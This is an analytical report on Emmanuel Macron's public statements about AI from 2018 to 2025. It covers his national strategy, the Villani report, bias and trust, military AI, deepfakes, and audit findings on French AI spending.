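# Emmanuel Macron on the risks and opportunities of artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2025

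## Macron's statements on AI and how to read them

Emmanuel Macron, President of France since May 2017, presented a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) in Paris in March 2018 and has spoken about the subject many times since. He has described AI as a danger to democracy and as a source of growth, and he has argued about how Europe should regulate it and how much of it Europe should own. Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* covers his 2026 address to the AI Impact Summit in India.

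A French president has real but limited power over AI policy. If the government supports him, he can steer national spending, although parliament votes on the budget. *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019) reports that the 2018 strategy came with more than €1.5 billion over his five-year term. He leads French diplomacy, so he can convene a summit or propose an international body. He also largely decides how France votes in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws. But he cannot make European law alone, because the European Commission has to propose it and both the European Parliament and the Council have to agree. The Council normally needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population, so the others can outvote France. He also does not decide what companies do. The €109 billion he celebrated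 at the Paris summit in February 2025 was private money, as he said in his speech, according to the official transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025).

His main statements on AI up to the end of 2025 are these:

| Date | Statement | Occasion and audience | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2018 | Speech at the Collège de France, Paris | Close of a day of debates; researchers, ministers, heads of AI companies | Official video and French transcript |
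| March 2018 | Interview with *Wired* | Conversation with Nicholas Thompson for an American technology magazine | Magazine interview |
| 12 November 2018 | Speech to the Internet Governance Forum | Opening of a UN forum at UNESCO in Paris; governments, companies, engineers, civil society | Full English text |
| October 2019 | Address to the Global Forum on AI for Humanity | Invitation-only conference in Paris, mostly Europeans and North Americans | Eyewitness account |
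| 3 December 2020 | Remarks to the Global Partnership on AI | Online summit hosted from Montreal; member governments and experts | Full English translation |
| 14 June 2023 | VivaTech | Start-up fair in Paris; questions from four entrepreneurs | Partial translation, agency reports |
| 17 November 2023 | Video message | Start-up event in Paris, while the EU was negotiating its AI law | Translated sentences |
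| 11 December 2023 | Speech in Toulouse | Event on innovation, days after the political deal on that law | Translated sentences |
| 23 May 2024 | Interview with CNBC | American business television, in VivaTech week | Excerpts with gaps |
| 6 February 2025 | Interview with CNN | Élysée Palace, days before the Paris summit; international television | Quoted fragments |
| 10 February 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit | Close of the first day; investors, founders, ministers | Official transcript, with errors |
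| 11 June 2025 | VivaTech | On stage with the heads of Nvidia and Mistral AI | Quotations in the trade press |
| November 2025 | Adopt AI | Closing speech to business leaders at the Grand Palais, Paris | Organiser's replay, agency report |

Macron's audiences changed over this period, which makes his statements harder to compare. Up to 2020 he spoke mainly to researchers, diplomats and the people who run the internet. From 2023 he spoke mostly to founders, investors and viewers of business news. If he said little about danger in a speech to investors, that is weak evidence that he had stopped worrying about it. On the evening of 10 February 2025 he told his listeners that "smart regulation" and the public interest would be dealt with the next day, when heads of state and government would meet.

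### The Collège de France, March 2018

The first speech was at the Collège de France, a research institution in Paris that gives free public lectures. Its advance notice, Collège de France (2018), described 29 March as a day of debate tied to the announcement of a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani and of the national strategy, which Macron would unveil at the close.

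Some fifteen French and foreign experts spoke that morning, several of them face to face with a minister or senior official. Cassard gives the programme. Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook and New York University, discussed the attractiveness of public research with the research minister, Frédérique Vidal. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed global competition with Antoine Petit, the president of the national research centre CNRS. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, talked with the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, about how to produce AI champions. Stuart Russell of Berkeley debated the limits and possibilities of neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers) with Stéphane Mallat of the Collège. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil spoke about biased data and its effects on democracy.

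The programme shows that the French state could bring these people to Paris and wanted to hear from them about research and industry. It is not evidence that any of them briefed Macron on the worst outcomes. Russell was already well known for warning that humans might lose control of very capable AI, and Altman and Hassabis ran laboratories that openly aimed to build it, but no session title mentions loss of control. In the exchange with Russell, Mallat said that AI needed demystifying and described it as a way of answering questions from data, such as which animal is in a picture.

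Villani's report shaped the strategy more directly. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned it, and the mission ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018 (Villani, 2018). Villani's small team interviewed 450 people in France and abroad and held a public consultation with 1,600 participants. The French title, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, plays on the word *sens*. A week after the launch, Villani told parliament that it meant giving AI a direction, making it meaningful and explaining it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2018).

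Villani's report has six parts. The longest sets out an economic policy built on data, and the others deal with research, jobs, the environment, ethics and inclusion. Separate chapters cover education, health, farming, transport and defence. Villani wanted the state to concentrate on health, mobility, the environment and defence, because he thought organisations in those sectors would not pool their data unless the state pushed them. He also warned that foreign companies opening laboratories in France would hire away its researchers unless public research improved. Among other measures, he proposed four to six research centres, with the computer science institute INRIA as the likely coordinator. Macron followed this proposal closely, announcing four or five institutes coordinated by INRIA.

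Other parts of the report anticipate later arguments. Mission Villani's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), the official summary, says that France and Europe would not necessarily win their place through a "European Google" and needed their own model. The ethics section covers algorithm auditing, predictive policing and lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

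Villani dismissed the more dramatic fears. The introduction to his report lists the "myth of the Singularity", the idea of a point at which machines surpass human intelligence and escape human control, among the stories that new applications feed. He told parliament that people might wake up to find technology dictating their actions, but he blamed that prospect on human thoughtlessness and conflict, and set aside the idea of a conscious AI that destroys humanity for its own good. The advice Macron had when he first spoke at length on AI therefore took misuse and dependence seriously but gave almost no weight to machines with aims of their own.

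### The terms

Villani told the same hearing that AI has no clear definition and that he had given up looking for one. The closest he came was to describe it as a very mixed set of algorithmic techniques that produce sophisticated results. The narrower terms in Macron's speeches and the debate around them are easier to define.

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind chatbots, that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many uses. Mistral AI, a French company founded in 2023, develops such models, and Macron cites it more often than any other firm as a European champion. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, in 2021. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the law has been in force since August 2024. Foundation models appear in its final text as "general-purpose AI models".

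Macron took a side in a dispute over how the AI Act should treat those models. The dispute centered on use-based regulation, in which the rules depend on what a system is used for. An employer who lets a model sort job applications has to meet strict requirements, while someone who asks the same model for recipes does not. The alternative is to put duties on the model's developer before anyone has chosen a use for it.

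Technological sovereignty is a state's or the EU's ability to build, choose and govern the technology it depends on. The "third way" is the French claim that Europe can offer a model distinct from the company-led American one and the state-led Chinese one. Officials were using the phrase by October 2019, when the Canadian law professor Michael Geist attended the Paris forum and wrote about it in *The Global Forum on AI for Humanity* (2019).

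The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, or GIEC in French) assesses climate science for the world's governments. In 2018 Macron proposed an "IPCC for AI", an independent world body of experts that would do something similar for AI. France and Canada developed the idea together, and it led to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), launched in 2020. NaCTeM's *Prof Tsujii attends dinner with Presdent Macron* (2019), a notice from a British text-mining centre whose adviser dined at the Élysée, calls the 2019 forum the formal launch pad for GPAI. The AI summits are a separate series of intergovernmental meetings, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. India co-chaired the Paris meeting, which France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit* (2025) presents as building on Bletchley and Seoul.

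Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, for instance through weapons, attacks on infrastructure or systems that escape control. Existential risk is the part of it that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. If attackers used AI to black out a continent for a winter and a million people died, that would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. A future in which people lived on but had permanently lost all control over their future to machines would be existential, even if nobody had died.

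The distinction matters because a politician may well fear AI-assisted weapons and still regard human extinction as science fiction, so a remark about one is poor evidence for a view on the other. Extinction is also one of the narratives that steer both the development of AI and the first attempts to regulate it, along with the singularity and the fear of falling behind, according to Pajot's (2024) study for the French institute Ifri.

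### How good the record is

Some of the speeches are publicly available in full. France Alumni, a state-run network for former foreign students, links to an official video and a French transcript of the Collège de France address. *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron* (2018) and *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron* (2020) give the UNESCO and GPAI speeches in English. Full texts show how much of a speech is about each topic, which is hard to tell from quotations. At UNESCO, for example, Macron's contrast between a "Californian" and a "Chinese" model was about the internet. He mentioned AI in passing and discussed it directly only near the end.

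Official texts still contain mistakes. The transcript of 10 February 2025 is the clearest case. Macron gave most of that speech in English, and whoever typed it up misheard some of it. The transcript has data centres needing "tips" and France among the European countries "manufacturing tips", though the next sentence correctly has "chips". It gives the investment total as €109 billion three times and as "9 billion" once. Europe should "depend the single market", where Macron must have meant "deepen". France exported "90 TeraWatt" of electricity, which should be terawatt-hours, because a terawatt is a unit of power, not energy. A reader can correct all of these from the context. But when Macron lists French and European start-ups and reaches defence, the transcript has "healthy" in place of a company's name, and the context doesn't show which company he meant.

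Some sources also get dates wrong. *Strategy on artificial intelligence*, published by Campus France, the state agency that promotes French higher education abroad, dates the Collège de France speech to 30 March 2018, but the Collège's own notice and Cassard's account both give 29 March.

Broadcast interviews reach the public as excerpts and quotations. CNBC (2024) released excerpts from what it called an unofficial transcript, in which some of Macron's turns are blank and the Paris summit is misdated "February 2015". The excerpts are still a better source than the news story drawn from them. In them, Macron says the challenge is to accelerate, innovate and invest while "regulating at the appropriate scale, meaning the global one". The version of the story that NBC Los Angeles ran ends the quotation at "appropriate scale", so he could be read as asking for lighter rules, when in the full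 sentence he is asking for worldwide ones. Later in the interview he says that the United States and China would have to take part. The CNN interview is harder to check because Ataman and Quest, in *Europe 'not in the AI race today,' French President Macron says*, quote him only a sentence or a phrase at a time.

The evidence is thinnest for 2023, when the quarrel over the AI Act came to a head. At VivaTech that June, Macron spent 16 minutes answering one question from Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, according to French Tech Journal's *Macron Explains France's AI Strategy At Viva Tech* (2023). The Associated Press report on the visit, *France's Macron wants to boost AI* (Corbet, 2023), quotes only one full sentence of his: "we're too far behind in terms of innovation and we're regulating too slowly". An Agence France-Presse story from the same month, which survives as GPS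 Daily's *Macron demands French AI champions*, quotes him calling it "the worst scenario" for Europe to invest far less than its rivals and begin with regulation. Read alone, the first quotation makes him seem impatient to regulate, and the second makes him seem reluctant. But the AFP story also reports that he urged the EU to pass its rules as soon as possible, so he seems to have wanted both regulation and investment, with investment coming no later than regulation.

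Headline writers also add their own interpretation. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023) rests on one translated sentence from Toulouse: "I think it's not a good idea and I say it in all honesty". The sentence doesn't specify what "it" is, and the headline writer took it to mean the EU's whole framework. Vanham and Gordon (2023) wrote up the June 2023 visit for *Fortune* under a headline that begins *France President Emmanuel Macron isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity*. Those words are not a quotation from Macron, and the headline puts quotation marks only around "invest like crazy", in its second half.

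## The harms he named: democracy, discrimination, disinformation and weapons

By December 2020, Macron had spoken publicly about biased algorithms, the abuse of health records, faked speeches, surveillance and machines that kill. His later warnings were mostly about the same dangers.

His broadest warning comes from the *Wired* interview of March 2018. He said AI could jeopardise democracy and "totally dismantle our national cohesion and the way we live together", according to Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018). His example was health care, where medical records could transform treatment or be abused by private companies. Such abuse might damage cohesion through insurance. An insurer that knew every customer's medical risks could charge the sick more or refuse to cover them, and people would no longer share the cost of illness as they do now.

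He was more exact about bias. He said that the algorithms of the French government and of companies that receive public money would be open, because he needed to be confident that they contained "no bias, at least no unfair bias", according to *French President* (2018), a notice from the American privacy group EPIC. He relied on competition to influence other companies, predicting that start-ups would win customers by explaining their algorithms and so push the rest of the industry to do the same, as Mawad (2018) reported for Bloomberg in *Tech Must Open Up About Algorithms as AI Takes Hold, Macron Says*.

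Macron objected only to unfair bias. He told *Wired* that he had to guarantee there was no bias by gender, age or other personal characteristics, "except if this is the one I decided on behalf of them". The exception is sensible, since any system that sorts people favours some of them. An algorithm that gives scholarships to poorer students first, for example, is biased on purpose. By Macron's standard, that bias is acceptable if an elected government chose it openly. Publishing the rules therefore matters a lot, because voters who can't see them can't tell a bias their government chose from one that came from the data by accident.

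At UNESCO in November 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT, Macron warned about disinformation. People had shown him tools that use AI to produce "completely fake speeches or evidence of an announcement", and he feared that fake images and doctored videos would become impossible to detect. He wanted "trustworthy third parties", especially journalists, to help establish what counts as proof. He put less faith in software, saying that AI could already recognise a terrorist video but could not yet identify irony and parody.

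Macron gave his fullest list of harms in his remarks to the Global Partnership on AI in December 2020. He said progress was already running into "negative externalities" and named four: mass surveillance, discrimination, cybercrime and disinformation. Economists use the term for harm to people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke that neighbours breathe. Macron had used it in 2018 to complain that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon paid too little tax in Europe to help with the damage they caused. In 2020 he used it for damage to democracy and fundamental freedoms, which he proposed to deal with through commitments, changes in behaviour and "sometimes regulation too".

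### Innovation and trust

The same remarks contain the formula that ties these harms to his hopes for AI. Mastering the technology takes progress on two fronts, "stressed from the outset as inseparable: innovation and trust", and "One is impossible without the other". Macron never set the reasoning out step by step, but his statements from 2018 to 2020 fit together like this:

1. AI will make lasting progress in France only if citizens accept it.
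2. Citizens will go on accepting it only if they trust it.
3. They will trust it only if they can find out how algorithms treat them, and if someone protects them from bias and from misuse of their data.
4. So safeguards are a condition of progress.

This argument is attractive to a president who wants the support of both start-ups and voters. If it is right, protecting people makes innovation last, so nobody has to choose between them. He told *Wired* that if the state does not deal with bias "from the very beginning", people "will eventually reject this innovation". His definition of success for the strategy included both a leading position in Europe and a majority of French people understanding and endorsing the change.

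Macron also had a practical reason for the argument. According to Cassard, the strategy he announced at the Collège de France had four main lines: building up talent and research, opening up data so that French champions could emerge, funding, and setting the terms of a political and ethical debate. Opening up data and holding the debate depend on each other. A company can't train medical software on French records if patients refuse to share them, and Mawad describes persuading Europeans to share more data as one of the keys to the plan. At UNESCO, Macron cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had then applied for six months, as proof that the approach works. He said that "far from restricting innovation, regulation builds the user trust that businesses need so much".

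The argument's weak point is its psychology. In the *Wired* interview Macron also advised people not to block change "because it's coming and people will accept it", which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that they will reject it. He may have meant that they accept it at first and turn against it later. But at UNESCO he observed that "we all trust our day-to-day digital tools almost blindly", despite the cyberattacks in the headlines. If that is true, companies can have the public's trust without providing any safeguards, and the conclusion doesn't follow. Macron could answer that one scandal can destroy blind trust. He did mention the data scandals emerging overseas as the GDPR arrived, but he gave no evidence that users had left the companies responsible.

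Transparency is also not the only way to earn trust. Asked about self-driving cars, Macron said that they would still need people "to make the critical choice at critical moments", as aeroplanes do. Airline passengers trust a plane because inspectors have certified it and a trained pilot is in charge, even though they haven't read the autopilot's code. Outside inspection and a person in charge could also earn trust for an AI system, even if nearly everyone it affects doesn't understand how it works.

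### A test at home: university admissions

In the spring of 2018 the French state was changing its own algorithm for university admissions. The old system, APB, had matched school-leavers to courses using their wish lists, their rankings and the number of places. Farchy (2018) wrote in *Le dispositif Parcoursup ne résout rien*, an opinion piece in *Le Monde*, that families found APB opaque and dehumanised and that it gradually lost its users' trust. APB would have given Macron a very good example of citizens turning against an algorithm they did not understand.

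In Farchy's account, which is less convenient for Macron, the algorithm had become a scapegoat for social and political choices that had nothing technical about them. If a popular course has 200 places and 2,000 candidates, someone has to decide who gets in, and a student who reads the source code will learn how the matching works but not why there are only 200 places. Transparency can show that a system follows its rules, but it can't make people like them.

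According to a ministry's written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, a law of 8 March 2018 provides for the release of the source code, a short specification and the algorithm of the replacement, Parcoursup, and this part of the law had to take effect within six months. That fits the promise Macron made to *Wired* later that March. But Parcoursup received an exception to the general transparency rules, and universities could keep their deliberations on applicants secret, as Le Monde's *Parcoursup le secret des délibérations sera maintenu* (2018) reported in May.

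The exception was contested from the start. A senator told the newspaper that it had no real effect because the GDPR and French data protection law contain similar rules. The senator cited an opinion of 22 March from the CNIL, the national data protection authority. Jean-François Balaudé, the president of Nanterre, favoured publishing the algorithm his university used to handle applications.

The result half met Macron's standard. An applicant could find out how the national platform processed the rankings that universities sent it, but she couldn't find out in the same way how a particular university had ranked her, which was the decision that mattered to her. If a department quietly marked down candidates from certain schools, the published code would not show it.

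### Harms that citizens cannot see

That applicant knows that the university turned her down, but she can't tell whether the same thing happened to everyone from her neighbourhood, because this kind of discrimination shows up only in figures for hundreds or thousands of people. She might trust the system for years while it treated her unfairly. Public distrust is therefore an unreliable sign of such harms, and an argument that rests on it gives a government little reason to look for them.

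The harms that Macron listed in 2020 pose another problem for the trust argument. Economists worry about externalities because a sale can satisfy both buyer and seller while harming someone else. A shopkeeper may completely trust a face recognition system that wrongly flags someone as a thief, and that person has no say in the matter. With disinformation, trust is part of the problem, because a faked speech does its damage when viewers believe it.

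Some harms would also arrive all at once. Macron told his UNESCO audience that cyberattacks could disrupt nearly all the hospitals in the countries represented there. If an AI-assisted attack did that, trust would collapse only afterwards, too late to prompt the safeguards that might have stopped the attack. The same would be true if a system escaped human control, a possibility Macron did not include in his lists of harms during these years.

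Some of Macron's own statements support a stronger argument. He told *Wired* that he had to "guarantee" the absence of bias, which gave the state a duty to find harm before the public notices it. In December 2020 he said that technology without safeguards could weaken democracy and threaten universal values. That objection holds even if nobody has lost trust in the technology. On this view, mass surveillance would be wrong even if most people liked it. But if safeguards protect rights, and not just the market for AI, they will sometimes be worth having even when they slow innovation, and somebody will have to choose between stronger safeguards and faster innovation.

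### Weapons

Macron told *Wired* that he was "dead against" AI that kills, because "I think you always need responsibility and assertion of responsibility". He did not appeal to trust on weapons, which would have been of little use because the people a weapon is aimed at do not get to accept or reject it.

The two news reports of this answer differ on what Macron opposed. According to Axios, he opposed the use of AI to kill, while Mawad reports that he opposed turning lethal weapons into autonomous objects that need no human intervention. Axios's wording would rule out a soldier firing a gun that software has aimed, but Mawad's would allow it. Macron's own reason fits Mawad's narrower version, because the soldier who fired can answer for the shot. In the same interview he named defence among the fields in which he wanted France to lead Europe in AI, so he can't have meant to keep the technology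 out of the armed forces.

French policy followed the narrower position. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely outside human control, but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under a human commander. In March 2024, in *Ordre du jour*, defence minister Lecornu (2024) announced a military AI agency, AMIAD, and compared it to the atomic energy commission that France had founded in 1945. He expected AI to bring major innovations in weapon systems. The agency's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, had been on the small team behind the Villani report.

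By January 2025 the French armed forces had recorded more than 400 uses of AI, ranging from ideas to working systems, according to *L'IA enjeux de défense*, a Ministère des Armées press kit for the Paris summit. It calls AI an indispensable ally in several areas, listing "the autonomy of weapon systems" first. Most of its examples keep a person involved. DEMAIA spots enemy vehicles in the video from an armoured vehicle's sights and alerts the crew. PROTEUS adds a camera and a computer to a 20 mm anti-aircraft gun, and its software predicts where a small drone will be a moment later and proposes an aiming point. The ministry says a moving drone several hundred metres away is almost impossible to hit without such help.

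Shooting down a drone is an easy case because nobody is on board. If the gun were pointed at a helicopter, the gunner would still be responsible on paper, but he might have only a second or two to fire, with no time to check whether the computer had picked out the right aircraft. The press kit lists shortening the decision loop as an aim, so that French commanders decide faster than their opponents. Each gain in speed leaves less time for the human judgement that responsibility depends on. Macron's 2018 principle requires a responsible person but doesn't specify how much that person must know or how long they must have to think.

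The ministry promises trustworthy and ethical AI, and it asks the agency to work out how to assess reliability in weapon systems. But its press kit contains no rule on who must authorise a shot. This is weak evidence about what French forces may do, since a press kit doesn't set doctrine, but it shows which part of the subject the ministry wanted to present to the public just before the summit.

Macron's own emphasis had also moved. In *Vœux aux armées depuis le Commandement de l'appui terrestre numérique et cyber*, his speech to the armed forces near Rennes on 20 January 2025, he did not repeat the 2018 principle. He listed "target selection by algorithm" among the threats of the age, along with the spread of drones and, in the future, "an enemy with an artificial face". He had just seen the agency's work, and later in the speech he told the forces that he expected them to be the best in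 AI.

In that speech, Macron also asked how the French could feel *confiance* (trust or confidence) while others put technology to such uses. His answer to a lack of trust in 2018 had been openness and protection from bias, but in front of soldiers in 2025 it was a stronger army. He also complained that Europe had too often regulated AI before innovating. A year later Macron (2026), in *Discours du Président de la République à l'occasion des vœux aux Armées*, admitted that France was behind on drones, because the Ukrainians had innovated brilliantly and manufacturers elsewhere had been quicker to learn from them. He wanted more investment in breakthrough technologies, including AI.

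Macron could want excellent military AI and still insist that a person answer for each death, so this was not a reversal. But the danger he stressed changed, from France or others building such weapons in 2018 to opponents having better ones by 2025.

### Children, authors and deepfakes

Macron raised two other concerns at UNESCO in 2018 and again at the Paris summit in February 2025. At UNESCO he said that online bullying was causing a growing number of suicides among young people. He wanted the largest platforms to be liable for hateful content, and suggested a new legal status for them, "content accelerator", between a publisher and a host. In the same speech he defended copyright to an audience he knew to be sceptical, arguing that if nobody fights for creators, the money goes only to those who distribute their work. In the summit speech he briefly promised that France would go on protecting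 "our children, our adolescents" and defending copyright and human creativity, but he announced no measure on either concern.

Trust is also a bad guide for children, since a twelve-year-old may trust an app entirely, and that may be what worries her parents. Protecting authors raises a different difficulty, because it burdens the companies that train models on their work, including French ones. In October 2024 Macron called the AI Act "a European victory for the rights of authors" in an interview with the entertainment magazine *Variety*, according to The Express Tribune's *Macron vows to keep Emily in Paris* (2024). Three months later he told the armed forces that Europe had regulated AI too early. The two remarks are compatible if he liked what the law did for authors, despite that burden, and disliked much of the rest.

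In the *Variety* interview, Macron also discussed deepfakes, realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI. He said they "can disinform, which can upset our democracies", and that for some people they can be a form of harassment, which could leave vulnerable people depressed. He wanted clear labels on AI-generated content, and he wanted to make those who spread it responsible for moderating it. Labels would help more with jokes than with deliberate fraud, because jokers have little to lose by admitting that a video is fake, while fraudsters will leave the label off.

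Four months later, on 9 February 2025, the eve of the summit, Macron himself posted a montage of deepfakes in which he danced to a 1980s hit, rapped and appeared as the television hero MacGyver. "Nicely done," the real Macron commented, before turning to what AI could do for health and energy. Some people said they thought someone had hacked his account, according to *Deepfake videos of Emmanuel Macron dancing, rapping and acting emerge online* (2025), an Agence France-Presse story published by Fortune.

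Macron had called deepfakes a danger to democracy, but he used them to advertise the AI summit. Experts quoted in the BBC's *Macron shares his deepfakes for AI summit attention* were divided. Paul McKay of the consultancy Forrester said that normalising deepfakes made it harder to tell what was real. Richard Whittle of Salford Business School welcomed the attention to the threat but feared that showing how easy the videos are to make would encourage people, including scammers, to make more. Philip Howard, who heads an international panel on the information environment, called the video an example of playful use but added that such videos often appear when the guidelines on public communication are unclear. Macron did tell viewers that the clips were fake, as he had asked others to do in October. The critics worried about people getting used to deepfakes, though one labelled joke is unlikely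 to have changed many people's habits.

Macron warned of "completely fake speeches" in 2018 and later became the subject of such fakes. In autumn 2025 the British fact-checkers Full Fact examined a video in which someone had altered his lips to match words he had not spoken. In early 2026 BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found an AI-made imitation of his voice in a clip of a press conference.

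The fake that angered Macron most was a December 2025 video, styled as a news broadcast, announcing that a military officer had taken power in France. It drew more than 12 million views after someone shared it on Facebook, according to Euronews' *Paris taken by a coup* (2025). A very worried African head of state wrote to Macron to ask what was happening. Macron told an audience in Marseille that the message had made him laugh at first, but the video had already spread widely. Facebook refused a request to block it, saying it did not break the site's terms of use. "These people are mocking us," Macron said of Facebook's owner, Meta, in remarks translated in heise online's *Fake news about coup*. Seven years earlier, at UNESCO, he had proudly announced that French regulators would work with Facebook's experts on proposals against hateful content.

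He now wanted French and EU laws that would let authorities have content removed if it "obviously endangers public safety through false, destabilizing information", and would require platforms to make sure that a real person stands behind every account. The coup video was false, but it is less clear that it endangered public safety. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, counts the harm as real because millions of people saw the video and it worried foreign officials. But anyone in Paris could see that there had been no coup, and a government that was merely embarrassed would be tempted to use a power to remove "destabilizing" falsehoods. In 2018 Macron had said that hard cases about speech would often have to go to a public authority or a judge, and the new power would need the same safeguard.

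Identity checks would not have helped much. Journalists from *Le Monde* traced the video to a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso, who had made it to show off his skills and sell training courses. He told them he had not wanted to get into politics, and he took the video down himself shortly after they called.

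## The case for speed: health, jobs and Europe's lag

Macron also warned that France would harm itself by moving too slowly on AI. "This revolution won't happen in 50 or 60 years, it's happening right now," he said at the Collège de France in 2018, according to the translation in Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy*. Three days earlier, one of his advisers had told reporters that France "missed the boat" on robotics and the internet and had no giants in those fields, according to VOA (2018). In May 2024, Macron called AI "an existential battle" for France and Europe, Euronews (2024) reported. He was referring to prosperity rather than human survival, since he added that their "ability to create wealth" depended on it.

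Put together from his speeches and his CNBC interview of May 2024, the argument runs:

1. AI will transform every sector, whatever France decides.
2. The countries that build it will gain growth and a say in its rules.
3. France and Europe are behind the United States and China.
4. So they must invest first and fast, because standing still is also a decision, and an expensive one.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Macron told CNBC that growth per head in Europe had been half the American rate for three decades, and he mainly blamed a lack of innovation, especially in technology. He also said that Europe has to "lead innovation" to be able to regulate, and that with more European AI companies, its governments would be "in the same discussion" as the American and Chinese ones.

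A country may not need to build AI to benefit from it or regulate it. A hospital in Lyon that reads scans faster gets most of the benefit whether the software comes from Paris or California, although the profits go to different places. The fields that Macron listed at the Paris summit in February 2025 (health care, energy, mobility and public services) are all areas where France could use AI built elsewhere. The EU wrote its data protection law although none of the big platforms were European, and Macron told CNBC that foreign companies have to respect European rules when they operate in Europe. Building AI matters much more if a foreign supplier might one day cut France off, but that concern is about independence rather than growth.

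The case for speed could justify helping French companies to build AI or helping everyone else to use it.

### €1.5 billion in 2018

Besides the €1.5 billion of public money, Macron's first plan counted on €500 million from private sources and aimed to double the number of people trained in AI, according to Campus France's *Artificial intelligence* (2018). The national audit court later reconstructed what happened to the public money in Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025):

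| Area | Planned (€ million) | Committed, 2018–2022 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| The wider economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education below doctoral level | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

The figures in the right-hand column are approximate. Officials had not tracked the money rigorously and had great difficulty reconstructing the amounts for the auditors, who could not establish a reliable figure for private funding.

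The zero is the most surprising entry, because Macron had said in the 2018 speech, "We must particularly focus on training." The new research institutes still did some teaching, and INRIA estimates they trained more than 13,000 people a year. But the government cancelled a €77 million research programme on digital education after more than two years of work, even though the prime minister had announced its launch.

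Research did much better. The state selected four institutes with 150 research chairs between them, and in 2019 it opened Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris that academics could use for free for open research. Jean Zay started with a capacity of 16 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), compared with 200 for the American machine Summit. Extensions raised its capacity to 37 petaflops by June 2022, but after each one, demand from researchers still exceeded capacity.

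The French-led BigScience project also produced Bloom, a language model that the Cour des comptes rates as similar in performance to OpenAI's GPT-3. Nobody turned it into a product like ChatGPT, which the auditors blame on the lack of strong management that could have brought together companies and enough money. This counts against the argument that France must invest first, because France had already paid for the research and no such product followed.

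### €500 million for "champions"

At VivaTech in June 2023, Macron announced €500 million in new funding to "create champions" in AI, Agence France-Presse reported. *Emmanuel Macron annonce un effort sans précédent de la France* (2023), a French government press release from two days later, allots €500 million to between five and ten research and training centres, mostly universities. Listeners could easily have supposed that the money was for start-ups, because Macron shared the stage with the chief executive of Mistral AI, then a four-week-old company with no product.

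The money was not all new either, since the Cour des comptes dates the first announcement of these "IA Clusters" to November 2021, a year and a half before VivaTech. The sum then shrank to the €400 million for nine universities that Macron spoke of in May 2024. The auditors found €360 million for nine clusters, with contracts of five years instead of the planned seven. A separate €40 million for professorships probably makes up the difference, but the state had committed none of it by mid-2025.

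The clusters also waited a long time for funding. They applied in 2022, the state made its first commitments in late 2024, and by 30 June 2025 it had paid out €61 million. The Cour des comptes attributes part of the delay to careful evaluation of the projects. It also blames the complicated management of the France 2030 investment plan, which paid for the clusters, and the habit of waiting for political confirmation at annual events such as VivaTech, where Macron called for speed.

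The rest of the second phase followed a similar course. In 2021 the government promised €1.5 billion of state money, but it eventually budgeted €1.055 billion. By mid-2025 it had committed €830 million and paid €289 million. For comparison, the EU aimed for €20 billion a year of public and private investment in AI across all its members in the decade after 2020, according to the European Court of Auditors (2024).

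Just before the Paris summit, the French government (2025) said France had invested more than €2.5 billion in AI since 2018. The auditors' figures for commitments under the two phases total about €2.1 billion, but they also cite an estimate of €3.4 billion for everything related to AI in France 2030. Any of these figures can be right, depending on whether chip factories or power projects count as AI spending, but none measures how much money had reached laboratories or companies.

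### 100,000 people a year

In May 2024 Macron wanted to increase the number of people trained in AI each year from 40,000 to 100,000. At the Paris summit he described the 40,000 as "data scientists specialized on AI", according to the official transcript. The underlying figures, from the clusters' programme, are 39,200 people in 2023 and a goal of 101,600 in 2030.

Few employers would call all of these people data scientists, since the 2023 total included 9,000 bachelor's students and 7,000 people in continuing education, but only 2,200 doctoral students. The goal for 2030 is 34,000 bachelor's students, nearly four times as many, but only 3,600 doctoral students. This plan is reasonable if France mainly lacks people who can apply AI in ordinary companies. It would do less to help France catch up with the laboratories that build the strongest models, which compete for a small number of researchers.

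### Building and using

The second phase was supposed to spread AI through the economy, but its budget for helping companies adopt AI was €10 million, or 1 percent of the total, while research and higher education got 65 percent. The government wanted 20 percent of firms with more than ten employees to use AI tailored to their business in 2030, up from 7 percent in 2025. The Cour des comptes concluded that the hoped-for acceleration had not happened. An earlier scheme matched AI developers with ten companies and seven public bodies that had a problem to solve, but these sponsors went on to use the result in only about one case in ten.

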